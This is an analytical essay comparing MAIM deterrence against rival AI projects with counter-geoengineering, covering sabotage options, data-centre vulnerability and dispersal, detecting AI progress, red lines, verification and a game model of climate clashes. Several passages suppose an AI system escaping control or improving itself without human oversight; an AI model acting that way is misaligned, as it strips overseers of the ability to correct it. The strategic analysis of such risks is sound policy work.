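The MAIM ladder goes from grey-zone measures straight to military action. It includes no step that would let a state stop a project without attacking something its rival owns. This seems to be the largest mismatch between the two proposals. Parker and colleagues may be right that counter-geoengineering would be less provocative than force, but their reason does not apply to most of the ladder.

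The boundary is a little less sharp than their definition suggests. They acknowledge that some people might see counter-geoengineering itself as a form of grey-zone conflict, and a state that lost a year's work to a chemical spray might agree. Still, losing an effect on the climate is different from losing the equipment that produced it, and a government would find the first easier to ignore in public.

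Two measures come closer to filling the gap for AI. A state can refuse to sell chips, or the machines that make them, without interfering with anything its rival owns. But only a state with some control over the supply can do this, and it does little about chips the rival already has. MIRI suggests the second measure, which is to apply deterrence earlier, when states manufacture advanced chips or gather them in data centres.

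The other measure is the "joint off-switch", which Hendrycks and colleagues mention among the ways to make MAIM more stable. It would let states stop a project together, which is much like neutralising it without an attack. But the project's owner would have to accept the switch beforehand, so it belongs more to a negotiated settlement than to a threat.

### What would countervail an AI project?

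B could also leave A's project alone and try to offset its effects. The obvious method is to build a matching system so that neither state can dominate the other, but this seems to be another form of racing.

*Against racing to AGI* counts a state as racing if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the goal of speeding up its own development and reaching AGI before others. A state that would be happy to finish second, or would slow down as soon as its rival did, is not racing. A rival would have trouble telling the difference, because it would see the same data centres and chip orders either way. And if arriving late is dangerous, even a state that only wants to tie has to hurry.

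*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) puts matching and sabotage in a single model of competition between states. Each state can add to its own stock of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, or degrade its adversary's. Some states may have an advantage in one resource, such as cheap electricity, but be short of another. Clancy and Naugle warn that an arms race might follow if states start to base their decisions on an adversary's relative power. The model is a diagram of causes and effects and has no numerical results so far. It can therefore show how a matching project might contribute to an arms race, but not how likely that is.

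Matching might also prevent domination, one of the two fears behind MAIM, but it adds to the other, loss of control. In the climate, B's warming at least offsets A's cooling in the global average, whereas two AI projects do not offset each other's accidents. To use invented figures, if each had an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one did would be 19 per cent. The real chances would probably rise if the two states were hurrying. If A later shut its system down, B would still have its own, and somebody would have to persuade B to give it up. In this respect a matching superintelligence is more like sulphur hexafluoride, which stays in the atmosphere for centuries, than difluoromethane, which breaks down within years.

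A narrower defensive programme looks better. Wildeford and Delaney think that adversaries could probably harden their nuclear systems against AI-enabled attacks, and so could still retaliate even if they were behind in AI. That would offset much of A's advantage without creating a second superintelligence. Hardening also easily meets the duration condition, because better-protected nuclear forces would do the world little harm if A abandoned its project.

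Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident that such defences would last. They say AI might find submarines or mobile missile launchers that now survive by staying hidden. They also list a missile shield as a possible superweapon, because a state protected from retaliation is freer to attack. So B's defensive programme would be reassuring only if it protected B's ability to retaliate without removing A's. No defence of this kind would help B if A lost control of its system.

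Stealing A's model is harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues place it on the rung for covert sabotage. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article explained the reasoning more clearly, saying that theft is arguably an attack on the project because it narrows the gap between the two states. In Parker and colleagues' terms, theft is countervailing, since A's project carries on undamaged. Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and might stay competitive that way even if its own industry fell behind. The objection to matching still applies, because there would then be two copies of whatever B feared.

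### How exposed data centres are

B can neutralise the project only if B can reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Building it underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Expanding the site tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult. Insiders and hackers could still damage an underground site, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

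Attacks in 2026 that used much cheaper weapons supported the first part of this argument. On 1 March, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services. UNIDIR calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres, and counts three targets. Clancy and Naugle count two, both in the United Arab Emirates, and attribute the damage at a third site, in Bahrain, to debris from a downed drone. The Modern War Institute reports that another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month later.

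The Iranian strikes on AWS data centres did lasting damage. In September AWS announced that it could not restore data and other resources held only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline six months after the strikes. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes permanent losses for customers in both countries. The strikes also disrupted banks and payment platforms, and side effects like these make a threat harder to justify.

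The strikes are good evidence that data centres are physically vulnerable, but weaker evidence for MAIM. The sites were commercial cloud facilities. UNIDIR found no public information on whether they were supporting military operations, and nobody has presented the strikes as an attempt to stop a superintelligence project. Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a planned 30-billion-dollar AI complex, but Clancy and Naugle wrote in June that it had not carried out the threat. The attacks also hit targets in the Gulf during a war that had already begun. Most American and Chinese data centres are on home soil, which the Modern War Institute thinks will protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

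Frontier computing is concentrated. The Modern War Institute says that training a model can use more than 100,000 specialised chips and that a single training run could soon need a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. It lists plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. More than ten thousand data centres operate worldwide, but the institute warns that much economic activity could come to depend on a few dozen very large ones. According to the Lowy Institute's *When war reaches cloud AI becomes target*, such concentration creates chokepoints that an adversary can identify, locate and strike.

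Planned power does not show how many computers are working, and some of these sites may never reach their advertised size. Even so, a saboteur in 2026 would have a fairly short list of places to look at.

### Hardening and dispersal

Critics of MAIM accept much of this but doubt that it will remain true, or that a saboteur could do enough damage to matter. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. It could also divide the work among many sites, or put a military project underground. They add that the United States could do these things to make attacking its projects seem pointless.

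MIRI doubts that any attack would reach enough of the hardware. It cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit. AI chips might be of several kinds and belong to different organisations, and operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power before it spread. If a developer lost 11 per cent of its chips and training slowed in proportion, a 100-day run would take about 112 days. MIRI expects missiles and drones to have similar trouble hitting all of the hardware. The argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, although one precedent is weak evidence. It is less convincing for missiles as long as the largest projects are housed in a few enormous buildings.

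Six people told Reuters that the UAE was already revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI complex because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi. The government was also considering moving infrastructure underground, including the AI project, according to *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026). In November, il Giornale's *Strutture sotterranee, l’idea degli Emirati per proteggere la propria economia* (2026) still described underground construction as an idea, so it is too early to say what the UAE will build or what it will cost.

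Hendrycks and colleagues call attempts to harden massive data centres "extraordinarily prohibitive and unwise". At least one rich government, the UAE, seems prepared to pay for some of it, but it is worried about Iran, and a site that could withstand Iranian drones might not withstand an American or Chinese attack. The episode also suggests that carrying out a threat can make it less effective next time, because it gives the victim and onlookers a reason to protect themselves.

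How much dispersal protects a project depends on how much of it has to survive. Suppose A spreads its computers evenly over ten sites, and B attacks each one with an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling it. If A needs five working sites to finish, dispersal helps B, whose chance of stopping the project rises to 99.8 per cent from 90 per cent against a single campus. If A can finish with just one site, B has to disable all ten, and its chance falls to 35 per cent. If each attack works only half the time, B's chance is 38 per cent when A needs five sites and 0.1 per cent when A needs one, compared with 50 per cent against a single campus. These figures assume that B can find every site and has enough weapons for all of them, which is generous to B.

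So dispersal is most useful to a developer that can manage with much less computing power than it owns. *Against racing to AGI* expects developers to move in that direction, as better algorithms, better chips and progress in training across many locations should eventually let them advance beyond the current frontier without big data centres. It argues that sabotage could slow the most advanced projects for a time but probably could not stop AI progress permanently.

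Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, so that these stay vulnerable. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation. The defender of MAIM in Wildeford and Delaney's comments suggests that states might also agree to keep their computing centralised, and thinks a state could impose some of this alone by threatening to attack any large underground data centre that a rival began to build.

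Keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage is difficult because governments have other reasons to protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want states to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which requires better security against hackers and insiders. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports suggestions that US data centres should have security closer to that of nuclear plants. A developer cannot easily shut out criminals while leaving its systems open to Chinese intelligence. An agreement to keep cybersecurity poor would be very hard to defend, though one against deep bunkers and missile defences might be workable.

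According to *Against racing to AGI*, a large project could use its own AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in its software, and better surveillance could expose intruders. Even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a very large effect. If hackers and covert saboteurs could no longer get in, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. The paper calls this dangerously unstable and notes that the danger would exist even if only some rivals lost their cyber options, since those states might then see few ways to survive other than a missile strike.

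Better cybersecurity would first remove the cheaper and less destructive forms of sabotage, which come closest to meeting Parker and colleagues' conditions. B would then have to choose between accepting A's project and bombing it. B might also bomb the wrong site. *Against racing to AGI* describes a case in which a state wrongly believes its opponent is training a dangerous system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work, and considers firing missiles at the data centre.

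## What rivals can see, and how early

A state that wants to stop a rival's project has to know that the project exists, how far along it is and who runs it, and afterwards whether the action worked. Parker and colleagues leave this out of their game, where B sees what A has decided. This omission matters little in the climate case, because a rival could follow most of the project by satellite. With AI, a rival can photograph the buildings but would struggle to learn what happens inside them.

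### Whether a project exists

Cooling the planet would take continuous flights by a fleet that does not exist yet. Wake Smith of Harvard estimates in a slide presentation that certifying a new aircraft would take about a decade and building the fleet would take about another ten years. Other states would probably notice these preparations long before any sulphur reached the stratosphere.

Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026), in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, conclude that a state could not cool the climate in secret. Satellites that already monitor sulphur from individual sources on the ground could pick up the plumes shortly after release, and observers could spot the aircraft. Civilians could use both methods, and either would reveal the program long before the climate changed in other countries. A state could easily hide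 a small experiment, but it would have almost no effect at the surface.

Satellites can also look for the reflective particles themselves, though these take longer to show. Lange, Niemeier and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments*, used a climate model to simulate releasing one or two million tonnes of sulphur a year above the Equator. They also simulated an instrument like one on the International Space Station, which measures how much light the atmosphere blocks at about 30 sunrises and sunsets a day. Even allowing for measurement error and natural variation, the particles stood out at all the latitudes examined once the layer had settled, which took about two years, but not in the first month.

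A million tonnes of sulphur makes two million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Lange and colleagues cite a need for 8 to 16 million tonnes a year to cool the planet by 1 °C, so this kind of instrument could reveal a programme between an eighth and a quarter of that size. In the first few months, B would do better to look for the fresh gas, as Smith and colleagues suggest. A programme of two million tonnes a year would release about 5,500 tonnes a day.

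Much smaller releases are harder to find. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding to observe stratospheric aerosol* that no existing satellite can rapidly detect a release of a few tonnes, or even tens of tonnes. They tested CAIRT, a proposed European satellite that would measure infrared light from the edge of the atmosphere. In their simulation, it measured plumes of 0.5 and 3.4 tonnes as 0.4 and 3.1 tonnes. They say it would find such plumes within hours to a few days. This detection time is less certain than the mass estimates, because the simulation used monthly averages and did not follow the plumes hour by hour.

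The European Space Agency decided not to build CAIRT, and several satellites that observe the stratosphere will probably stop working in the next few years. B might therefore miss A's first experiments, but it would be very unlikely to miss a programme big enough to harm B.

A large AI project is also conspicuous, at least from the outside. But the project rivals fear, an intelligence recursion, could run on the same chips as ordinary research and customer services, and it might not need any new buildings. B could know where all of A's data centres are and still not know whether the recursion had begun.

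Jason Ross Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers in August 2025, gave four reasons why states would struggle to monitor each other's AI progress. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, it may come in bursts, many organisations contribute to it, and spying on it can provoke the other side. The number of organisations also makes the projects harder to find. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, and others in allied European countries.

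He thinks China has the easier task for now, because American laboratories have lax security and a closed state can watch for foreign spies more freely. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, so American analysts can study them directly.

### How far it has got

The progress of a cooling programme can be judged largely by the tonnes of sulphur it releases each year. The climate responds measurably only after months or years of flights, so the two sides have time to negotiate. If B waited another month, the temperature would barely change, and B could still counteract the flights afterwards. The two sides can also discuss more than whether A should stop. Parker and colleagues suggest that B might use its threat to change how A cools the planet or who controls the programme.

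Slow detection could cause disputes too. MacMartin, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Timescale for Detecting the Climate Response to Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* that a planet cooled by particles would not have the same climate as one kept at the same temperature by lower greenhouse gas levels. B might worry most about its rainfall. If a drought came in the second year, B would know exactly how much sulphur A had released, but it might not be able to tell whether A had caused the drought and might blame A anyway.

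AI progress has no physical measure equivalent to tonnes of sulphur. Arnold says proponents of MAIM rely too much on computing power, chips and data centres, which a state can observe. He argues that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a model released by a Chinese company in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies needed for their frontier models, and credited better algorithms, among other things. Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

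The example shows that counting chips can mislead, but the surprise did little lasting damage. R1 only brought DeepSeek close to the leading American companies, and DeepSeek published the model for anyone to examine. A government that wanted a decisive advantage would presumably try to get far ahead and keep its model secret.

Counting a rival's chips can miss much of its progress, because better data and better training recipes don't show up in satellite photographs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the same amount of computing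 went about 44 times as far in 2025 as in 2019. These experiments were tiny compared with a frontier model, so the true figure for the leading companies could be quite different.

Bursts of progress in AI would make all these signs less useful. Arnold warns that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and deploy it, or lose control of it, before its rivals clearly understood what had happened. In the geoengineering case, B can correct a wrong estimate of A's progress the following year, but an AI rival may not have that long.

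### The acceleration of 2026

A real acceleration in 2026 gives some idea of how late outsiders can learn of one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, contains the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next.

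According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the three models typically gave the correct continuation a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent.

The evaluation group METR then worked out how fast the loss had been falling, using OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the same sample of the company's own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). From 2022 until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After the trend changed in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

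The public therefore learned of the change about nine months after it began. The real delay was longer, because METR dated the models by their release and OpenAI must have trained them earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years, and one that took six months would have finished before anybody published the figures.

Outsiders did have other clues. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR had already found that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every three and a half months, down from seven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked for an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived and found one in three of its four measures. These measures track what finished models can do, so a rival could have learned from them that AI was improving faster, but not that pretraining was the reason.

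Rivals also had hints about pretraining itself. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explains the jump. OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A rival could have pieced this together in the spring, but would have had much less idea of the size of the change. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's figures as "finally" some evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving.

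Even with the full figures, outsiders disagree about the cause. gw's explanation is ordinary human research that was delayed and then applied all at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still updated) discusses a similar puzzle at Anthropic, whose models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. Some people credit AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspects a late start on large-scale reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The cause matters to B, a state worried about an intelligence recursion, because B might have to act soon if AI systems were speeding up their own development but could wait if engineers had fixed an old problem.

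Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A spy who had stolen only the loss figures would have missed that improvement. Still, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks loss is a much better guide than computing power alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

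Foreign intelligence services may have known more than the public did. A loss record is only a short list of numbers, and proponents of MAIM think capable states can get into most laboratories. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", which suggests OpenAI, at least, did not think its rivals already had it.

### Who runs it

A threat has to reach somebody who can stop the project. In the climate case, B could most easily identify that person or government at the start, from the aircraft, their bases and the fresh plumes. In Sellitto and colleagues' simulation, the particles first formed over one stretch of longitudes, then spread around the globe in the following months. A state that noticed the particles only after they had spread would know that somebody was cooling the planet but might not know who.

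Private companies can make it harder to establish who is responsible. Anja Chalmin, writing for the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor, reports that Stardust Solutions, a start-up based in Israel and the United States, has raised 60 million dollars for outdoor experiments with stratospheric particles. A government that objected could complain to either country or to the company, and each might say that the decision lay elsewhere. That claim would be harder to maintain for a full programme, because some government would have to allow the airbases for its hundreds of aircraft.

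Frontier AI already depends mainly on private companies. Arnold says the leading Chinese firms have close ties to their government and must assist it when asked. American firms are more independent, so B would find it harder to tell whether a new model was a product or part of a national bid for dominance.

B might not be able to tell who controls the project from the government's behaviour either. MIRI suggests that a state may let its companies press ahead because it fears that intervening would spoil its chance of winning. To B, this could look like ordinary commercial freedom. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can trace the sabotage to B. But B still needs to know who controls the project, or it may threaten a government that is unable or unwilling to stop the company.

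### Whether the counteraction worked

If B tried to neutralise A's particles, it could check the result by measuring how many were left. For the smaller release in Lange and colleagues' simulation, the measurement error at the height of injection ranged from 3 per cent at some latitudes to 47 per cent near the South Pole in winter. So B could probably tell if it had removed half of a settled layer. B would also need to know how much A was still releasing, since A might be replacing the particles as fast as B removed them.

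Heavy injections can also make the layer so thick that this type of instrument receives almost no sunlight to measure, a problem examined in *Investigating the zero transmission problem in satellite solar occultation measurements* (Lange, Niemeier and colleagues, 2026). The instruments would still work higher up. After Mount Pinatubo erupted, a similar one continued to provide data from above about 24 kilometres.

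Countervailing would be harder to check. B could measure how much warming gas it had added to the air, but would need much longer to tell from temperatures whether the gas had offset A's cooling. In the meantime, both sides might misjudge their progress and release too much.

The results of AI sabotage range from obvious to almost invisible. Satellites would show a bombed data centre, but not whether the developer had copied the model elsewhere. After a covert attack, the attacker might know that its malicious code had run, but not whether engineers had noticed and restored an earlier version.

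Public tests would not help much. The top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose by about 3.5 points between December 2025 and March 2026. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.3 Codex, one of the leading models in that period, was about six points wide. If sabotage had slowed progress by a third that winter, nobody could have seen it in the index.

A developer might also lie about the damage. Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates how advanced their AI is, since this makes sabotage less likely. After an attack, A would have the same reason to exaggerate its losses, and B might then think the attack had succeeded and stop looking.

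### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

Arnold gives an example of each kind of mistake. In the first, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States therefore sabotages a harmless project, and China may retaliate. In the second, American spies fail to notice that China has started using a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

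B cannot avoid one mistake without risking more of the other. Suppose it thinks a project is dangerous with probability *q*. It expects to lose *L* if it lets a dangerous project finish, and sabotage costs *s* and always works. B does better to attack when

*qL* > *s*.

In the three-stage game, *L* was 2 and *s* was 1, so B should attack only if the project is more likely than not to be dangerous. If *L* were 50, B should attack at any probability above 2 per cent. The more B fears superintelligence, the less evidence of danger it needs before attacking.

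Suppose that one project in 20 is dangerous, and that B's intelligence service raises the alarm about 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm would be right about a third of the time. B should ignore an alarm if *L* is 2, but should attack after every alarm if *L* is 50, and about two in three of those attacks would hit a harmless project. If better intelligence cut the rate of false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, about five alarms in six would be right.

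Both kinds of mistake also weaken deterrence. A has a reason to hold back only if harmless projects are less likely to be attacked than dangerous ones. In the example, holding back lowers A's risk of attack from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. If B's intelligence were so poor that the figures were 60 and 40, A would gain much less by holding back and might as well build.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that states would spy on and misjudge each other anyway. But good information matters more under MAIM than in an ordinary race, because states promise safety to rivals that avoid the most dangerous methods, and they can't keep that promise if they can't tell which rivals have avoided them. The danger grows if one state, expecting another to attack on weak evidence,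 considers attacking first.

A cooling programme seems much less likely than an AI project to cause a false alarm. A volcanic eruption can put similar amounts of sulphur into the stratosphere, but rivals would know that an eruption had occurred.

### Where to draw a red line

States could reduce the guesswork by agreeing on a red line, an announced threshold that would provoke a response if crossed. In MIRI's essay on MAIM, David Abecassis says a good red line has to meet three conditions: a state can't do the forbidden thing without crossing it, rivals can see when the state crosses it, and they can explain clearly where it is. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose fully automated AI research as the main red line. Abecassis thinks this would come too late and be very hard to monitor.

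One of his objections is speed. He writes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. Even if it took months, he thinks a response at that stage would leave little margin for error. His essay does not contain the figure of days to weeks that Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to him.

He also expects a state to approach the line in small steps. AI systems might do slightly more of the research each month, and B might never be able to name the month in which A crossed the line. Even developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. This objection has become stronger as AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

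Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about speed with their estimate of months to years, and they deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but they think states could start with a fairly loose threshold and make it clearer through regular talks, or through early, limited sabotage if talks failed.

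A vague threshold can probably deter a rival, but the comparison with cyberattacks is less helpful on visibility. If an attack shut down the American power grid, the United States would know immediately, so the attacker would be unsure only about the response. A state developing AI may also doubt that its rival would notice it crossing the threshold, and an ambiguous threat is much weaker if that state expects to cross unseen.

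The lines that would be easier to see would track the danger less closely. MIRI would draw the line at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, but a limit there would also cover harmless projects and might miss a dangerous one that used its computers unusually well. A limit on automated research would be closer to what B fears but much harder to check. Solar geoengineering avoids this choice almost entirely, because satellites can measure the amount of sulphur a state releases, and that amount determines the cooling. States could still argue about small annual increases, but all of them could check the amount.

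### Spying, inspection and verification

States watch each other's AI projects mainly by spying, and Arnold fears that spying could make the rivalry worse. If state B gained enough access to see how far state A had got, it might also be able to steal the technology and catch up. A would respond with more secrecy and counterespionage, which would make B more suspicious. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but Arnold notes that failed missions sometimes came close to causing dangerous escalation. Monitoring stratospheric sulphur would require much less spying.

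Inspection could provide the information without the theft. Hendrycks and Khoja mention two methods, location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. A server at a known location could check roughly where a chip was by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replied within two thousandths of a second would have to be within 300 kilometres of the server. This could help B find chips that A had moved to a secret site, but it would not show what the chips were being used for.

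AI-assisted inspection is meant to fill that gap. In principle, an AI system could examine a data centre's records and report to the other side only whether the site had broken a rule, without any foreign inspector seeing the code. To trust the system, both states would have to agree on who built it and make sure nobody had tampered with it. They would also need to know about every site, because the system could examine only the records it received.

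MIRI sees a problem with how states would get inspections. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that B could demand them by threatening sabotage. But the argument is circular if B's threat applies only when A crosses a certain line, because B would need inspections to know whether A had crossed it. MIRI thinks B might have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, which it says seems to be unprecedented.

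A simpler option might be for B to make A's refusal to admit inspectors the red line, since B can see whether A lets them in. Hendrycks and Khoja hint at this when they say that a state that rejects transparency and continues to fortify its projects would confirm its hostile intentions. But A might refuse for ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, and B would then have to attack a possibly harmless project or back down.

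None of these AI methods seems ready for two hostile governments to rely on. In August 2025, Arnold complained that MAIM depended on AI-assisted verification tools that did not yet exist and might arrive too late. A month later, Hendrycks and Khoja called the picture of how the methods could work "early yet promising". The most visible progress in late 2026 was voluntary. Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and that they must avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, which is close to the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose.

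These figures could help rivals agree on what to measure, and Pachocki hopes they will lead to shared limits. But they are not verification, because OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, so another government could not repeat the test, and a company could hide its best model by leaving it out of the figures.

The climate side is further ahead, but work remains there too. The research organisation Reflective expects any agreement on stratospheric injections to need verification, to confirm that members follow the agreed plan and to find undeclared releases. Injections at different places, times and amounts would leave different patterns of particles, and Reflective wants researchers to model these patterns in advance so that observers know what to look for. An inspector could then check, without entering the country, whether a state had released sulphur where and when it said it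 would.

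## How counteraction escalates

In the two-move game, B either counteracts or does nothing. Real states would also have to decide how much to cool or warm, and each could respond to the other by doing more. Heyen and colleagues include this choice in a second, fuller model. In that model, two states that disagree strongly enough push the temperature in opposite directions, and they stop only because each extra step costs more than the last. Rising costs may not limit states that sabotage each other's AI projects in the same way.

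### Choosing how much to cool or warm

State A chooses a temperature change, *g*A, and state B chooses another, *g*B. Negative numbers mean cooling and positive numbers mean warming. Both changes affect the whole planet, so they add up:

*T* = *g*A + *g*B.

Each state pays for its own intervention, at a cost of

(*c*/2)*g*².

Cooling by 2 °C therefore costs four times as much as cooling by 1 °C. Each state also has a temperature change that it would like best, *T*i (*T*A for A and *T*B for B), and its benefit from the climate is

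−(*b*/2)(*T*i − *T*)².

The benefit is zero when a state gets exactly the temperature it wants, and it falls faster the further the planet is from that temperature, whether too warm or too cold. A state's payoff is this benefit minus the cost of its own intervention. The ratio θ = *b*/*c* is high when a wrong temperature does a lot of harm and changing it costs little.

*T̄* is the average of the two states' preferred temperature changes, and Δ is how far each state's preference is from that average. A wants more cooling than B, so A prefers *T̄* − Δ and B prefers *T̄* + Δ. In an example from Heyen and colleagues, economies grow fastest at an average temperature of 13 °C. Before industrialisation, A averaged 16 °C and B averaged 10 °C, and both have since warmed by 3 °C. A would now like to cool the planet by 6 °C, while B would like to keep its temperature unchanged, so Δ is 3 °C.

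For any given action by B, A's best response is

*g*A = θ/(θ + 1) × (*T*A − *g*B).

B follows the same rule with the letters swapped. The bracket contains the change A would need to make to reach its preferred temperature, given what B is doing. A makes only part of this change, because each further fraction of a degree costs more and is worth less. With θ = 2, A makes two-thirds of it.

### From free driver to climate clash

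If states can only cool, and they disagree enough, A does all the cooling and B does nothing. B may want some cooling too, but it gets more than it wants and cannot undo the excess.

This changes once B is able to warm the planet. The first small amount of warming costs B next to nothing, because the cost depends on the square of the amount. It is worth something to B whenever the planet is colder than B would like. So B starts warming as soon as A's cooling, which is θ/(θ + 1) × (*T̄* − Δ), goes beyond B's preferred change, *T̄* + Δ. Rearranging this condition gives

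Δ > −*T̄*/(2θ + 1).

Below this threshold, B wants to add to A's cooling, and the ability to warm makes no difference. Above it, the two states clash. Since they choose simultaneously, the outcome is the pair of choices in which each is the best response to the other:

*g*A = θ*T̄*/(2θ + 1) − θΔ

*g*B = θ*T̄*/(2θ + 1) + θΔ.

If *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *T̄* = −2 and Δ = 0.8, A would like the planet to be 2.8 °C cooler and B would like it 1.2 °C cooler. Their disagreement, Δ, is twice the 0.4 needed for a clash.

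| | A's change | B's change | Total change | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States can only cool | −1.87 °C | 0 | −1.87 °C | −2.61 | −0.44 |
| States can cool or warm | −2.40 °C | +0.80 °C | −1.60 °C | −4.32 | −0.48 |

B now spends money warming a planet it wanted to cool. A responds by cooling more, because B's warming has left the planet further from the temperature A wants.

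A gets a worse temperature, and its costs rise from 1.74 to 2.88. B gets a better temperature, which is worth 0.28 but costs it 0.32. B's mistake is hard to avoid because, if A had kept its cooling at 1.87 °C, B could have warmed the planet by 0.44 °C and cut its loss from 0.44 to 0.15. A's response wipes out that gain. Heyen and colleagues prove that, above the threshold, the arrival of counteraction always hurts A and lowers the combined payoff of A and B. B loses only if θ is above about 1.62, so B can gain slightly when interventions are expensive.

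The clash is wasteful, but in this example both states still prefer it to an untouched climate, which would give A −7.84 and B −1.44. In the two-move game, the clash was worse for both than doing nothing, and A held back because it feared that outcome. Here the threat of a clash would not persuade A to give up cooling altogether. With these costs and this average, A would prefer an untouched climate to a clash only if the disagreement Δ were above about 1.8. Below that level, B could at most hope that A would agree to cool less.

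### What limits the clash

The states in the model choose simultaneously, but it is easier to see why the escalation stops if they take turns. Suppose A starts with 1.87 °C of cooling. B responds with 0.44 °C of warming, A adds 0.30 °C of cooling, B adds 0.20 °C of warming and A adds 0.13 °C of cooling. B's first response is two-thirds of the 0.67 °C by which A's cooling exceeds what B wants. After that, each response is two-thirds of the one before it, so the steps shrink towards zero and the totals settle at 2.4 °C of cooling by A and 0.8 °C of warming by B.

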